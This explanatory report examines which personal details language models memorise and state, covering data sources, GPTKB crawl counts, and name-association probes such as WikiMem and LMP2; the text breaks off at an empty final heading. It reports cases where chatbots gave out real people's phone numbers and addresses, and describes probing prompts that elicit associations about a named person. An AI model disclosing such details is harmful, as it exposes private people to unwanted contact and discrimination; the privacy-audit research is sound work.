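# Personal identifiers memorised by language models: which kinds appear, for whom, and whether children's data is exposed

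## What counts as a personal identifier, and how a model comes to repeat one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from web pages, which contain many facts about people. After training, a model may output some of these facts, such as a bishop's religion or an engineer's phone number, without looking them up. A fact is memorised if it is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set by training, because it was in the training text. Memorisation is often useful, since a model that held no facts could answer few questions. It becomes a privacy problem when the fact exposes a person to strangers, and the severity depends on the kind of detail and how it got into the answer.

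### Identifiers, attributes and their risks

A personal identifier, such as an email address, phone number or home address, singles out a person or lets others reach them. A personal attribute, such as religion, disability, gender or net worth, is a fact about someone that does not single them out by itself. A stranger can use an identifier to phone someone or turn up at their home. An attribute can lead to discrimination or embarrassment, but only once someone links it to a name.

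*Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) draws on legal definitions from several countries to sort personal details into six classes. In the last column below, we apply the distinction between identifiers and attributes to these classes.

| Class | What it covers | Examples | Identifier or attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-centred | Traits true of a person at birth, mostly hard to change | Nationality, gender, caste | Attribute |
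| Society-centred | Traits that develop during life and have a special legal status in many countries | Immunisation status | Attribute |
| Social-based | Membership of groups | Player on a softball team, student at a named university | Attribute |
| Character-based | Strings of letters and digits | Phone number, email address, credit card number | Identifier |
| Records-based | Lasting documents that are not generally available | Health or financial records | Both: the record points to a person and its contents describe them |
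| Situation-based | Facts tied to one place or moment | Date, time, GPS location | Attribute alone, identifier in combination |

The same paper sets out four levels of risk. A detail is low risk if it fits a large group of people, and medium risk if it fits a small group and is not sensitive. It is high risk if it identifies one person or exposes something sensitive about a small group, and extreme risk if it identifies one person and exposes something sensitive about them. By these definitions a nationality is low risk, a place on a named team medium, a phone number high, and a named patient's diagnosis extreme. The paper counts character-based details among the most critical, but calls them high risk in one passage and extreme in another. This inconsistency is understandable, because a phone number reveals nothing sensitive unless it appears with other details, such as a name and a diagnosis.

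Attributes can also identify a person when combined. Subramani and colleagues cite work by Latanya Sweeney, founder of the Data Privacy Lab, who concluded that gender, birth date and postal code are together enough to identify 87% of people in the United States. Privacy researchers call such details quasi-identifiers. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026), a paper on chatbot memory, distinguishes them from direct identifiers and from confidential attributes such as medical conditions.

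European law classifies personal data differently. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. These are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Organisations may not process any of these unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Phone numbers, home addresses and net worth are not on the list. An audit would therefore have to look for both the special categories and contact details to find, for example, a person's religion and the phone number a stranger could use to reach them.

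### How personal details enter the training text

Most training text comes from web crawls, in which software visits pages and saves what it finds. C4, a collection of about 365 million English documents, comes from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped pages. Its makers discarded pages with obscene words, placeholder text or fewer than five sentences, but a page that lists people's phone numbers can pass all of these filters.

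Subramani and colleagues read the 100 documents in C4 in which their software had flagged the most personal details, between 999 and 6,888 in each. Thirty-one were dumps of mobile numbers with the owners' full names and phone companies. Eight were US voter lists with names, addresses and voter numbers, five were family trees, and five were logs of bank transactions. But about 98% of the documents with any personal detail had six or fewer, scattered through ordinary pages and often close to a name.

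Total counts of identifiers are less reliable than individual examples because search patterns can also match other text. The 2023 team's patterns flagged 74 million phone numbers in the Pile, another widely used collection of training text, built from 22 smaller ones. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) wrote stricter rules for US and Canadian numbers, checked a sample by hand and estimated about 300,000. Computer text contains many other ten-digit strings that can look like phone numbers. For example, 2147483647, the largest value that a common type of integer can take, begins with 214, the area code for Dallas. Email addresses have a more distinctive format, and the estimate for them fell only from 13.8 million to 12.6 million. They outnumber North American phone numbers in the Pile by roughly forty to one, which gives a model far more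 chances to memorise an email address than a phone number. Some later collections are filtered for such strings. The makers of Dolma, the training text for the open model OLMo, detected and masked them.

### How training stores a detail

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. In the main stage of training, called pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this step across the whole collection of text. *SoK*, a survey of memorisation by Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), describes two further stages, in which developers train the model on example questions and answers and then adjust it according to ratings of its replies. These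 later stages can teach a chatbot to decline a request for someone's number, but the number may remain in the parameters.

A language model learns statistical links between words that occur near one another rather than storing a person's details in a table, and these links can be false. *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an expert report for the Council of Europe (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025), cites the case of a German journalist whom a chatbot blamed for crimes he had reported on. His name had appeared repeatedly in articles about the trials.

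A language model takes the user's text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while random sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a prompt ends just before a ten-digit phone number, each digit is one token, and the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.4 at every step, higher than any other token. Greedy decoding then produces the correct number every time, but random sampling produces it with probability 0.4 to the tenth power, or about once in 10,000 attempts. If even one correct digit ranks second, greedy decoding never produces the number, although random sampling sometimes does.

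Verbatim reproduction means that the output matches a piece of training text character for character. The usual test gives the model the tokens that preceded a detail in the original document, applies greedy decoding and checks for an exact match. The test is clear-cut and repeatable, but *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), which uses this method, acknowledges that deployed products seldom use greedy decoding and that a narrow focus on exact copies can give a false sense of privacy. For example, the test would miss a phone number that a chatbot gives with different spacing, even though the chatbot has disclosed it just as fully.

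Models never reproduce most of the strings in their training text. Repetition is the best-established reason why they reproduce some. Barberá and Popa-Fabre report a finding that models generate a sequence present ten times in the training text about a thousand times as often as a sequence present once. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models trained on text with duplicates left in produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on text with duplicates removed. The copies need not be exact, since a model can piece a passage together from overlapping versions, as *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes in its review of the research. Larger models also memorise more, and *FictionalQA* (2025) describes consistent evidence that they do so after fewer repetitions.

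It is less clear why models memorise one string more easily than another when both occur equally often. *Beyond the Black Box* cites a law that simpler, more predictable text is easier to memorise. Yet *Beyond Frequency* (2025) found that about 79% of the memorised samples it studied had low redundancy, meaning that little in them was predictable from the rest. The two findings seem to conflict for phone numbers, whose digits follow almost no pattern. Repetition is the safer guide, and it suggests that a number printed on hundreds of pages is at much greater risk of being memorised than one that a private person posted once.

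### Four ways a phone number can reach an answer

Helen Marsh is an invented person who repairs pianos in Ohio, and her phone number is 614-555-0142. If a user asks a chatbot for her number and it replies with those ten digits, it could have produced them in four ways, and the user can't tell which from the reply alone.

A model may memorise Marsh's phone number because her website lists it, a dozen business directories copied it, and the crawl collected all of them. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three prompts that might bring it out: the exact text that came before the number on a training page, a question that merely names Marsh, or a general request for some phone numbers. A model probably memorised the work number of Rob Price, a Business Insider reporter. Meta's chatbot gave out his number as its own in 2024,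 and ITC.ua, a technology news site, thought it most likely that the number was in the training data. If Marsh's number is memorised, taking down her website won't remove it from the model, because the parameters already hold it. Only the developer can retrain or edit the model, or block the number in its output. Taking down the page helps only with models trained on later crawls.

The model may instead infer the number from clues. If the user's prompt mentions that the shop's fax is 614-555-0143, a model can reach the right answer by changing one digit. Luo and colleagues inspected apparent cases of memorised phone numbers and found that many were of this kind, with most of the digits already in the prompt. Text in the prompt that gives away part of the answer is called a cue. Email addresses are especially easy to infer from cues because so many follow the pattern of first name, last name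 and company. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, cites an experiment in which models also inferred traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts, with up to 85% accuracy. If the model inferred the number, Marsh can't have it erased, because the model holds no record of it. The developer can at most train the model to refuse such requests.

Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer, so a chatbot may retrieve the number by reading Marsh's page and copying the digits. For *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked several chatbots for his own details. ChatGPT supplied a former number and address, apparently from a PDF of a public-records request he had filed in 2016. Grok, Claude and Perplexity refused to give his number, and Gemini pointed to his email addresses instead. Retrieval is the easiest case for the person concerned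 to remedy, because whoever runs the page can delete the number and a search engine can drop the page from its results. Once the copies are gone, the chatbot can no longer find the number.

Finally, the model may invent the number. A model with no information about Marsh can still produce ten digits in a plausible format. Ten digits allow ten billion combinations, so the model will almost never produce her real number by chance, and Hartmann and colleagues therefore consider it unlikely that a model could guess a personal identifier. But so many numbers are in use that an invented one can easily belong to somebody else.

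A Spanish case from 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell these origins apart. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that an engineer named Fernando received at least eight calls and messages between August and October from people looking for an online pharmacy, a bicycle shop and other businesses. Google's Gemini had given out his number in most of the cases he could trace, and ChatGPT in one. Fernando suspects that the number belonged to a company before he took it over in 2021. In *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026), the AI safety researcher Linda Petrini found it plausible that the chatbots were picking up numbers that web pages link to businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, thought the models might have generated the number without such a source. Models do not produce digits evenly at random, so the same invented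 number can recur. *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Google also suggested the number was invented, and that a Google search for it found nothing. The failed search makes live retrieval less likely, but the number could still have come from an old directory in the training text. If the number was invented, Fernando has no page to take down and can only ask Google and OpenAI to block it. Petrini noted that he can make this request under the GDPR.

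An auditor has some ways to tell memorisation, retrieval, inference and invention apart. Switching off web search removes retrieval, and stripping cues from the prompt removes the easiest inferences. Searching the training text for the detail helps to distinguish memorisation from invention, but outsiders can do this only if the developer has published that text. Hartmann and colleagues describe a stronger test: train a second model on the same data without the record in question and see whether it still gives the answer, though the cost makes this impractical for the largest models.

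### The questions an audit must answer

The audit should first establish which kinds of detail a model states, because a million phone numbers would call for a quite different response from a million occupations. It should then establish whom the details concern. Public figures are widely written about because of their office, work or fame. Private individuals have little or no public role, whatever traces they have left online. Children, meaning people under 18 unless a study or law sets another age, may be either. Next, the audit must find out how reliably the model gives a detail, meaning whether it is correct for the person named and whether it appears in ordinary use or once in 10,000 attempts. Only then is it worth tracing the detail's origin, which determines who can remove it. Harm should be assessed last because it depends on all the earlier findings. Even an incorrect detail can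 cause harm, as when Gemini gave the wrong number for the pharmacy and Fernando's phone rang.

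## Counting personal details across everything a model states

Most tests of a model's factual knowledge start from a list of questions, so they find only facts that somebody thought to ask about. This seriously limits privacy audits, because nobody can list in advance everyone a model may hold facts about. Asking the model for the list doesn't work either. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew, and it replied that it did not know any.

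The researchers instead used GPTKB v1.5, which holds about 100 million statements from GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models available in summer 2025. It is an elicited knowledge base, built by asking a model about one subject after another and storing its answers. Anyone can then count for how many people the model stated a religion or phone number.

### How the crawl works

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues devised the method in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) and first ran it on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They then ran it on GPT-4.1 in *GPTKB v1.5* (2025). Both runs began with a single subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush.

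The program prompts the model for all the facts it can give about Bush as triples, each made of a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". It then has the model separate values that name particular people, organisations, works and so on from dates, web addresses and loose phrases. MIT is a name, so the program next prompts for facts about MIT. In the 2024 run this led from Bush to Alan Turing in two steps and to Kyoto in three. The program covers everything one step from the starting point before it moves to the next layer, and both runs stopped at a depth of ten layers. The choice of Bush matters little, since almost any starting point soon leads to New York or the Second World War and from there to everything else.

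GPT-4.1's raw answers contain about 936,000 different names for relations, many of them variants of one another, such as *isA* and *instanceOf*. A second program merges similar names, working from the most frequent relation to the least. For each name, it finds the closest match in meaning among the more frequent names and merges the two if their similarity score, where 1 means identical, passes a threshold. For a relation that occurs *f* times, the threshold is 1.4 × log *f* / log *F*, kept between 0.75 and 0.95, where *F* is the count for the most frequent relation.

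The most common relation in the 2024 run was used about 3.1 million times. Given that count, a relation with fewer than about 3,000 statements is merged into a more common one at a similarity of 0.75, while one with more than about 25,000 keeps its own name unless the similarity exceeds 0.95. Rare relations are therefore merged most easily, and a relation that holds private people's contact details is likely to be rare. After merging, v1.5 had 381,000 relations.

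The GPT-4.1 crawl took 18 days and cost $14,136 in OpenAI fees. It produced entries for 6.1 million entities, meaning people, places, works and other named things. GPT-4.1 labelled 1,200,692 of them *person* or *human*, roughly ten times as many as *film*, the next most common label. Ghosh and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound on the number of people the model has data about. GPT-4.1 gave each entity only 1.08 labels on average, so the count would miss a man labelled only *footballer*. But some people have two entries under different forms of their name, and such duplicates inflate the total number of entities by at least 2%.

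### What the keyword search found

Ghosh and colleagues chose eight kinds of potentially sensitive information: gender, race or ethnicity, religion, disability, sexual orientation, contact details, finances and military matters. They searched the relation names for strings such as "gender", "address", "email" and "networth", kept the relations that fitted, and counted the distinct subjects that had at least one such statement. Except for military matters, they counted only subjects labelled *person* or *human*. Each share below is their count divided by the 1,200,692 persons.

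| Detail | Persons with the detail | Share of all persons | Identifier or attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 270,694 | 22.5% | Attribute |
| Religion | 81,675 | 6.8% | Attribute |
| Ethnicity | 49,799 | 4.1% | Attribute |
| Sexual orientation | 4,594 | 0.4% | Attribute |
| Net worth | 2,253 | 0.2% | Attribute |
| Disability | 1,273 | 0.1% | Attribute |
| Race | 395 | 0.03% | Attribute |
| Phone number | 2 | under 2 in a million | Identifier |
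| Email address | 1 | under 1 in a million | Identifier |
| Home address | 0 | 0 | Identifier |
| Income | 0 | 0 | Attribute |

GPTKB v1.5 lists personal attributes far more often than identifiers. For every person with a phone number listed, about 40,000 have a religion listed. The military search found map coordinates for 55,265 subjects and a handful of statements about bases and planned deployments, all of it public. A separate check on people under ten raised no privacy concern.

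Ghosh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1's knowledge is "virtually without any sensitive content". That description fits the contact details but is much harder to accept for the attributes. Religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and health are all special categories of data under Article 9 of the GDPR, and disability will usually count as health data. Between 81,675 and 137,736 people in GPTKB v1.5 have a statement of this kind. The upper figure, 11.5% of all persons, assumes that nobody appears in more than one of the relevant rows. Many of these people are dead and so not protected by the GDPR, but the published counts do not separate them from the living.

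The list of eight also omits political opinions, which Article 9 covers. In a passage on political bias, the same paper counts 11,781 statements of membership in the US Democratic Party and 9,452 in the Republican Party. Most of these probably concern politicians, who choose to make their party public. Still, the total of 21,233 statements exceeds the number of people listed under each of five attributes in the table, including sexual orientation and disability.

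### Do the attributes follow fame?

Ghosh and colleagues argue that sensitive attributes appear mainly when they relate to why a person is known. Religion is stated mostly for bishops, rabbis, monks, priests and other religious leaders. Disability appears for Paralympic athletes, and sexual orientation for activists and celebrities who support LGBTQ rights. The most frequent value for race or ethnicity, "African-American", appears almost entirely for people known for activism or jazz, politicians of the Reconstruction and civil rights periods, and victims of hate crimes. They write that addresses and phone numbers belong to organisations, and that net worth, which they also class as an identifier, appears for celebrities.

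This is a plausible account of how an encyclopedia works, since an article on a bishop mentions religion in its first line, while one on a chemist may never mention it. It also fits the finding that GPT-4.1 stated gender for fewer than a quarter of the people it described, even though it could have guessed nearly all of their genders from their names.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the table's counts, however. The paper gives examples for each attribute but doesn't report what share of the 81,675 people with a stated religion are clergy, or how many of the 1,273 with a stated disability are athletes. It also doesn't identify the two people with phone numbers or the one with an email address, although it attributes phone numbers to organisations. These may be organisations that GPT-4.1 mislabelled as people, or celebrities with a published booking line. The three records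 are the only direct evidence in the collection about people's contact details, and looking them up would take a few minutes.

The explanation also fits victims of hate crimes only in a narrow sense, and it is little comfort to survivors or their families. Their ethnicity is part of why people write about them, but they did not seek office or fame, and many were private individuals until somebody attacked them.

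A better test would be to take a random sample of the people with each attribute and check how many have a biography in an independent reference work. Hu and colleagues report that only 43% of subjects in the whole knowledge base appear in Wikidata, the structured database run alongside Wikipedia. That figure covers subjects of every type, and the missing 57% include variant spellings and invented things as well as obscure people. Even so, it means we can't assume that everyone in GPTKB v1.5 is famous merely because GPT-4.1 produced their name.

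### What the keywords missed

A keyword search finds a relation only if the name kept after merging contains the keyword. GPTKB's *location* relation holds 1,072,795 statements and combines at least 238 other relation names. The merged names include *homeCity*, *streetLocation*, *locationOfHouse* and *addressLocality*, so a search of the remaining names for "address" would miss the last of these. GPTKB also merged *countryOfResidence* into *countryOfCitizenship*. The zero for home addresses therefore means that no relation with "address" in its remaining name applied to a person. Some statements about where people live must be under *location*, though the examples on its page include an airport, a theatre, a film and a fictional doctor, and none gives a private street address.

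Statements about residence can also have the place as the subject and the resident as the value, as do the 48,137 statements in GPTKB's *notableResident* relation. Ghosh and colleagues counted subjects labelled as persons, so they would have missed all of these even with "resident" on their list. Naming a town's famous resident is much less specific than giving a home address, but one of the names merged into this relation is *notableOccupant*, which suggests that some of the places are single buildings.

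The search also leaves out family details. GPTKB's *grandparent* relation has 12,129 statements, and there are separate relations for spouses, siblings, parents and children. Its *neverMarried* relation has 532 statements, and the examples on its page include the painter L. S. Lowry, Wilbur Wright, the fossil collector Mary Anning and many princesses. Those examples harm nobody's privacy, but statements about relatives might, since a grandchild may have an entry only because someone else is famous.

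Criminal records are the most serious omission. GPTKB has a relation for convictions, and its page displays 20 random statements. Eighteen have a person as the subject, and the other two are about a bombing and a genocide and give a person's name as the value. The offences range from war crimes and espionage to contempt of court and a taxi driver's drunk driving. Another relation covers criminal charges, which are weaker than convictions because the accused may later be acquitted. Only one of its 15 examples includes a later outcome ("later overturned"). Ghosh and colleagues knew of the conviction relation, since they used it as an example of a negative fact when they compared political parties, but they did not include it among the sensitive details. Most of the people in these examples are known for their crimes, so the link with fame partly holds, but a conviction can affect a person for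 decades, and wrongly attributing one is more damaging than most other errors.

Some of the missed relations support the claim about identifiers. GPTKB's *mainLibraryAddress* relation contains 18 full street addresses, and those shown all belong to public library systems. Another GPTKB relation lists phone numbers that are meant for the public to call, for helplines such as Lifeline Australia and the US National Domestic Violence Hotline.

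Websites are among the most common values that are not names, appearing in more than 800,000 statements. Most of them probably belong to companies and institutions, but a personal website can serve as an identifier because it often has a contact form or an email address. Birth dates are also common and help to identify people when combined with other details, but the keyword search did not cover them.

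Searching the values would have been a stronger test than searching the names of the relations. An email address contains an @ sign whatever the model calls the relation, and phone numbers, though less uniform, mostly follow a few national formats. The database already separates names from other values, and a computer could easily search the 43 million or so values that aren't names. Ghosh and colleagues searched values elsewhere in the same paper and found tens of thousands of image file names. Until somebody does the same for contact details, the counts of two and one are best read as minimums.

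### People and details outside the crawl

Helen Marsh, the invented piano repairer from Ohio, can enter GPTKB only if GPT-4.1 gives her name in answer to a question about something else, such as her town or a client, within ten layers of the crawl's starting point, Vannevar Bush. The model must then identify her name as a name and return at least one fact about her. If no other answer leads to her, the crawl never queries her name, even if the model's parameters contain her details. GPTKB therefore favours people who are linked to many other subjects, and a low rate of phone numbers among them is weak evidence about the rate for people like Marsh.

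Even for people the crawl reaches, the wording of the prompt affects what the model states. In the prompt published with the 2024 run, Hu and colleagues asked for all known facts, but suggested giving 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. GPT-4o-mini followed these suggestions closely, giving ten statements for about 860,000 of its 2.9 million entities and fifty for another 66,000. A list of ten facts about a minor politician will normally cover occupation, nationality, party and birthplace, so it could easily omit an office number the model has memorised.

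Asking the same question repeatedly would reveal more details. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In the largest cluster, 52 runs returned about 21 statements each and 79 different ones in total, some of them paraphrases, so a single answer showed about a quarter of the total. Giordano and Razniewski (2025) point out in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* that the 2024 crawl was one run from one starting subject, in English only, with the temperature at zero. At that setting the model always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding), so the crawl missed any detail that only random sampling would produce.

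The v1.5 crawl used the same starting subject, depth limit and English prompts. Hu and colleagues accept that methods of this kind only establish a lower bound on what a model knows. Ghosh and colleagues likewise say that their analysis offers no formal privacy guarantee, and they distinguish it from research in which an attacker tries to extract private data. Their near-zero counts are good evidence that GPT-4.1 rarely includes contact details when asked for general facts about a person. The counts can't show whether the model never memorised those details, or memorised them and learned in later training to leave them out. The description "well-filtered", which Ghosh and colleagues also use, assumes one of these explanations.

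### How many of the statements are true

GPT-4.1 generated the statements in the knowledge base, and many are wrong. To check a sample, Ghosh and colleagues searched the web for each triple's subject and value, then had a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, judge the triple against the first five results. The second model was meant to rely on those results, not its own memory. It judged 74.2% of statements about people true, 6.5% plausible and 19.3% false, which was slightly better than for most of the other domains they examined. Sport had the lowest share of true statements, at 67.5%, and politics had the highest share of false ones, at 27.3%.

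The true error rate may be somewhat lower. Hu and colleagues checked 100 statements from all domains by hand and found 14% incorrect, against 19.5% for the automatic method, although the two methods agreed almost exactly on the share that was correct. Either rate implies many errors in a collection this large. If 19.3% of the statements about religion and sexual orientation were false, GPTKB v1.5 would give the wrong religion for roughly 16,000 people and the wrong sexual orientation for nearly 900. These figures only give a sense of scale, because nobody has measured accuracy for individual attributes, and statements about religion may be much more reliable for a bishop than for a musician.

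Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 statements that they could not verify by hand. In 32 of them the subject was real but the value was wrong, usually because it belonged to something related. For instance, one triple listed William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had served the 17th. Nine more had subjects that were non-existent, ambiguous or very obscure, and in the last nine the relation made no sense, probably because of a faulty merge. A wrong fact can do harm when it is attached to a real name, and this was the most common error in this small sample. In a mild example from the 2024 run, GPT-4o-mini's record for the cartoonist Jorge Cham was mostly correct but included a made-up name for his spouse.

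GPTKB v1.5 identifies each subject by name alone, so it can mix up people who share a name. If GPT-4.1 had facts about a novelist called Helen Marsh as well as the piano repairer, both sets could end up on one page, with the novelist's religion beside the piano repairer's town. The web check can also mix up namesakes, since a search for an obscure person often returns pages about someone better known. The accuracy figures are therefore least trustworthy for private individuals, for whom the web offers the least evidence.

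### Crawls of newer models

OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-4.1, and by 2026 researchers had crawled some of them. The closest counterpart is GPTKB 2.0, which Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski built from GPT-5.1 and describe in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026). It took 70 days and $6,992 to build, and it contains 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities.

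The main improvement is in telling namesakes apart. Each entity has its own number and a one-sentence description, and whenever a name comes up, the program compares it with existing entries before creating a new one. This separates 131,990 entities that share a name with at least one other. In manual checks, 98 of 100 merges between identical names were correct. One of the two errors confused Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a sixteenth-century Duke of Urbino, with a Holy Roman Empress of the same name. The program is less reliable when it treats a different name as an alias, and 9 of 100 such merges were wrong. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a public website where anyone can see which candidates the program considered for an entry and find out whether a wrong statement came from a mix-up of names.

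The statements in GPTKB 2.0 also appear far more accurate than those in v1.5, but part of the gain comes from a change in the test. A manual check of 200 statements found 94.5% true, and an automatic check of 1,000 found 92.8% true. The automatic judge could now read the description of each subject, which the model had written itself. Without the description, 80.0% were judged true and 7.7% false. These figures are the fairer ones to compare with v1.5, which had 75.5% true and 19.5% false, although the two tests used different judges. Neither paper gives a separate figure for persons.

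Neither paper counts sensitive details. Some relation pages for GPTKB 2.0 can be inspected, and they look much like those for GPT-4.1. The relation *hasAddress* in GPTKB has 1,095 statements, and the examples include a public square in Portland and a government building in Washington. Another relation, *address*, has 1,061 statements, and its examples include the Kennedy Center for the Performing Arts. GPT-5.1 described *address* as one entity speaking or writing to another, even though the values are street addresses, so an auditor who relied on the descriptions would have skipped it. Far fewer statements cover where people live. GPTKB's *residencyLocation* relation has 179, mostly at the level of a city or region, and *residencyAt* has 39, including one about the television character Meredith Grey.

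Attribute counts, however, can differ greatly between models. GPT-4.1 produced 196,000 triples describing a subject as female and 168,000 describing one as male, whereas GPTKB 2.0 has about 70,000 male entries and 34,000 female ones. The prompts and the handling of duplicates also differed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear, but it is a reason not to treat the 6.8% for religion as typical of language models.

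Other crawls have collected prose. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles without search, about a million from GPT-5-mini and 120,000 each from Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), which presents a browsable edition of about 1.3 million articles, reports that 68.4% of GPT-5-mini's claims had support in outside sources, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% could not be checked. Articles have no relation names, so a count like the one for GPT-4.1 would have to search the text for phone numbers and phrases about faith or health. That would take more work, but it would come closer to what users read.

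Repeating the count is easier for GPT-5.1 because GPTKB offers the 2.0 collection as a free 366-megabyte download. An auditor would not have to pay for a new crawl, and could also search the values for email addresses and phone numbers.

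## Testing what a model associates with a particular name

The GPTKB crawls could reach a person only if the model named them in an answer about something else, and they recorded only the facts it gave in response to a general request. An association probe avoids both limits. The auditor starts with a named person whose details they already know and tests whether the model ranks the true value of an attribute above other plausible values. The auditor can therefore ask about Helen Marsh, the invented piano repairer from Ohio, and about attributes such as blood type that a general request would rarely elicit.

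### How WikiMem separates a person from the average

Staufer built WikiMem, a set of more than 5,000 sentence templates for 243 attributes of people, including occupation, hair colour and criminal convictions. The attributes come from Wikidata, where each appears for at least 100 people. Every attribute has a plain sentence, such as "Helen Marsh's occupation is nurse", and ten paraphrases, because small changes of wording can alter a model's output. For each attribute, Staufer also sampled 100 false values of the same type from other people's entries.

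The program puts the person's name and each value into the sentence and calculates the negative log-likelihood, a score that is higher when the model gives the sentence a lower probability. To get the score, the program takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to each token and adds up the results. A value with a probability of 4% adds 3.22 to the score, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.61. The rest of the sentence is the same for every value, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

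Surprise alone is a poor test, because some values are likely for anybody. WikiMem therefore makes two corrections. It repeats the sentence with a neutral subject, "This person", to measure the model's predictions for an unspecified person. It also repeats the sentence with scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod" for "Jane Doe", to measure how much any similar-looking name would shift the result.

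Suppose that Marsh comes from Dayton, and that a model assigns these invented probabilities to three possible birthplaces:

| Birthplace | After "Helen Marsh" | Surprise | After "This person" | After "Neleh Marsh" | Score after neutral correction | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dayton (true) | 1% | 4.61 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 3.00 | 2.30 |
| Chicago | 2% | 3.91 | 1% | 2% | 0.69 | 0.00 |
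| London | 4% | 3.22 | 5% | 6% | −0.22 | −0.41 |

The model gives London the highest probability as Marsh's birthplace, but London is even more likely after "This person", so that probability is not evidence of a link to her. Dayton is twenty times as likely after her name as after the neutral subject, and the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00. Part of that rise comes from the kind of name she has, since Dayton is also twice as likely after "Neleh Marsh" as after the neutral subject. Subtracting the logarithm of 2 leaves 2.30. Dayton ranks first, and the test counts her birthplace as memorised for this wording.

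If S is surprise, the final score for a value is [S(neutral) − S(name)] − [S(neutral) − S(similar names)], where S(similar names) is an average over the scrambled versions. Staufer gives the two brackets equal weight, so the neutral subject cancels out and the score is S(similar names) − S(name). The scrambled names are therefore the only correction in WikiMem, and an imperfect one, because "Jane Eod" still suggests a woman while "Enaj Doe" hardly does.

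Staufer ran the test on 15 open models with 410 million to 70 billion parameters. It covered the occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship of 200 people from Wikidata. Half had a high web presence and half a low one, judged by the page views, length and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles. If a model ranked values at random, a single true value would come first about once in 101 tries. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, ranked a true value first 38.8% of the time for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known ones. Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, did so 19.4% and 6.9% of the time, and had no memorised fact for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people.

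These rates depend heavily on how many wordings must succeed. Staufer's strict rule counts a fact only if all eleven do. If one is enough, Llama 3.1 8B exceeds 80% for the well-known group. The lenient count exaggerates how firmly a model has memorised a fact, but it may better reflect the privacy risk, since a stranger needs only one wording that works.

Llama's rate for gender was already low, and it fell almost to zero in the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions, while the rates for the other four attributes rose. Staufer suspects that added safety constraints are the cause. The correction for similar names may also be a cause, since a model that infers gender from a first name will often infer the same gender from a near-copy of it, and the test then subtracts that shared association.

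The evidence is also mixed on whether telling the model more about the person helps. Staufer added up to four true facts, such as citizenship and occupation, before the test sentence and found that memorisation rates fell in every model. But *Hubble* (2025), a study of models trained on text with planted biographies, found that an attacker who already had most of the facts about a person inferred the rest significantly more accurately than one who had only a name. The two studies scored success differently, which may explain the conflict. If *Hubble* is the better guide, a test that supplies only a name will miss some of what a model has memorised.

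WikiMem covers fewer people and models than its list of attributes suggests. Even the lesser-known people in it have a Wikidata entry, which Marsh wouldn't have. It also requires the model's probability for a sentence the auditor wrote, which the companies behind the most widely used chatbots don't provide.

### Adapting the test to closed models

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) avoids the second problem by presenting the test as a spelling correction. In its browser-based tool, the Language Model Privacy Probe (LMP2), a user enters a full name, chooses some of 50 attributes and types in the true values. The tool cuts each value to its first two characters. For Marsh's birthplace, it would send "Helen Marsh's place of birth is Da" and instruct the model to output only the corrected last word.

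The tool repeats the request in up to five wordings, each with the opening "Da" and then with 20 random openings, such as "Wu" or "En", in its place. The random openings serve the same purpose as WikiMem's false values. An attribute with five wordings and one true value therefore takes 105 requests. If "Dayton" keeps appearing in the answers, even with openings that don't fit it, the model associates Marsh with Dayton.

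LMP2 ranks the answers by giving 95% of the weight to how often each one appears and 5% to its average probability, after subtracting the figure for a neutral subject. It also reports a confidence score, which is high when the answers converge on one value and low when they scatter. Unlike WikiMem, LMP2 doesn't correct for similar names, so if the model associates "Marsh" with English speakers, that association remains in the result.

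### Famous people and invented names

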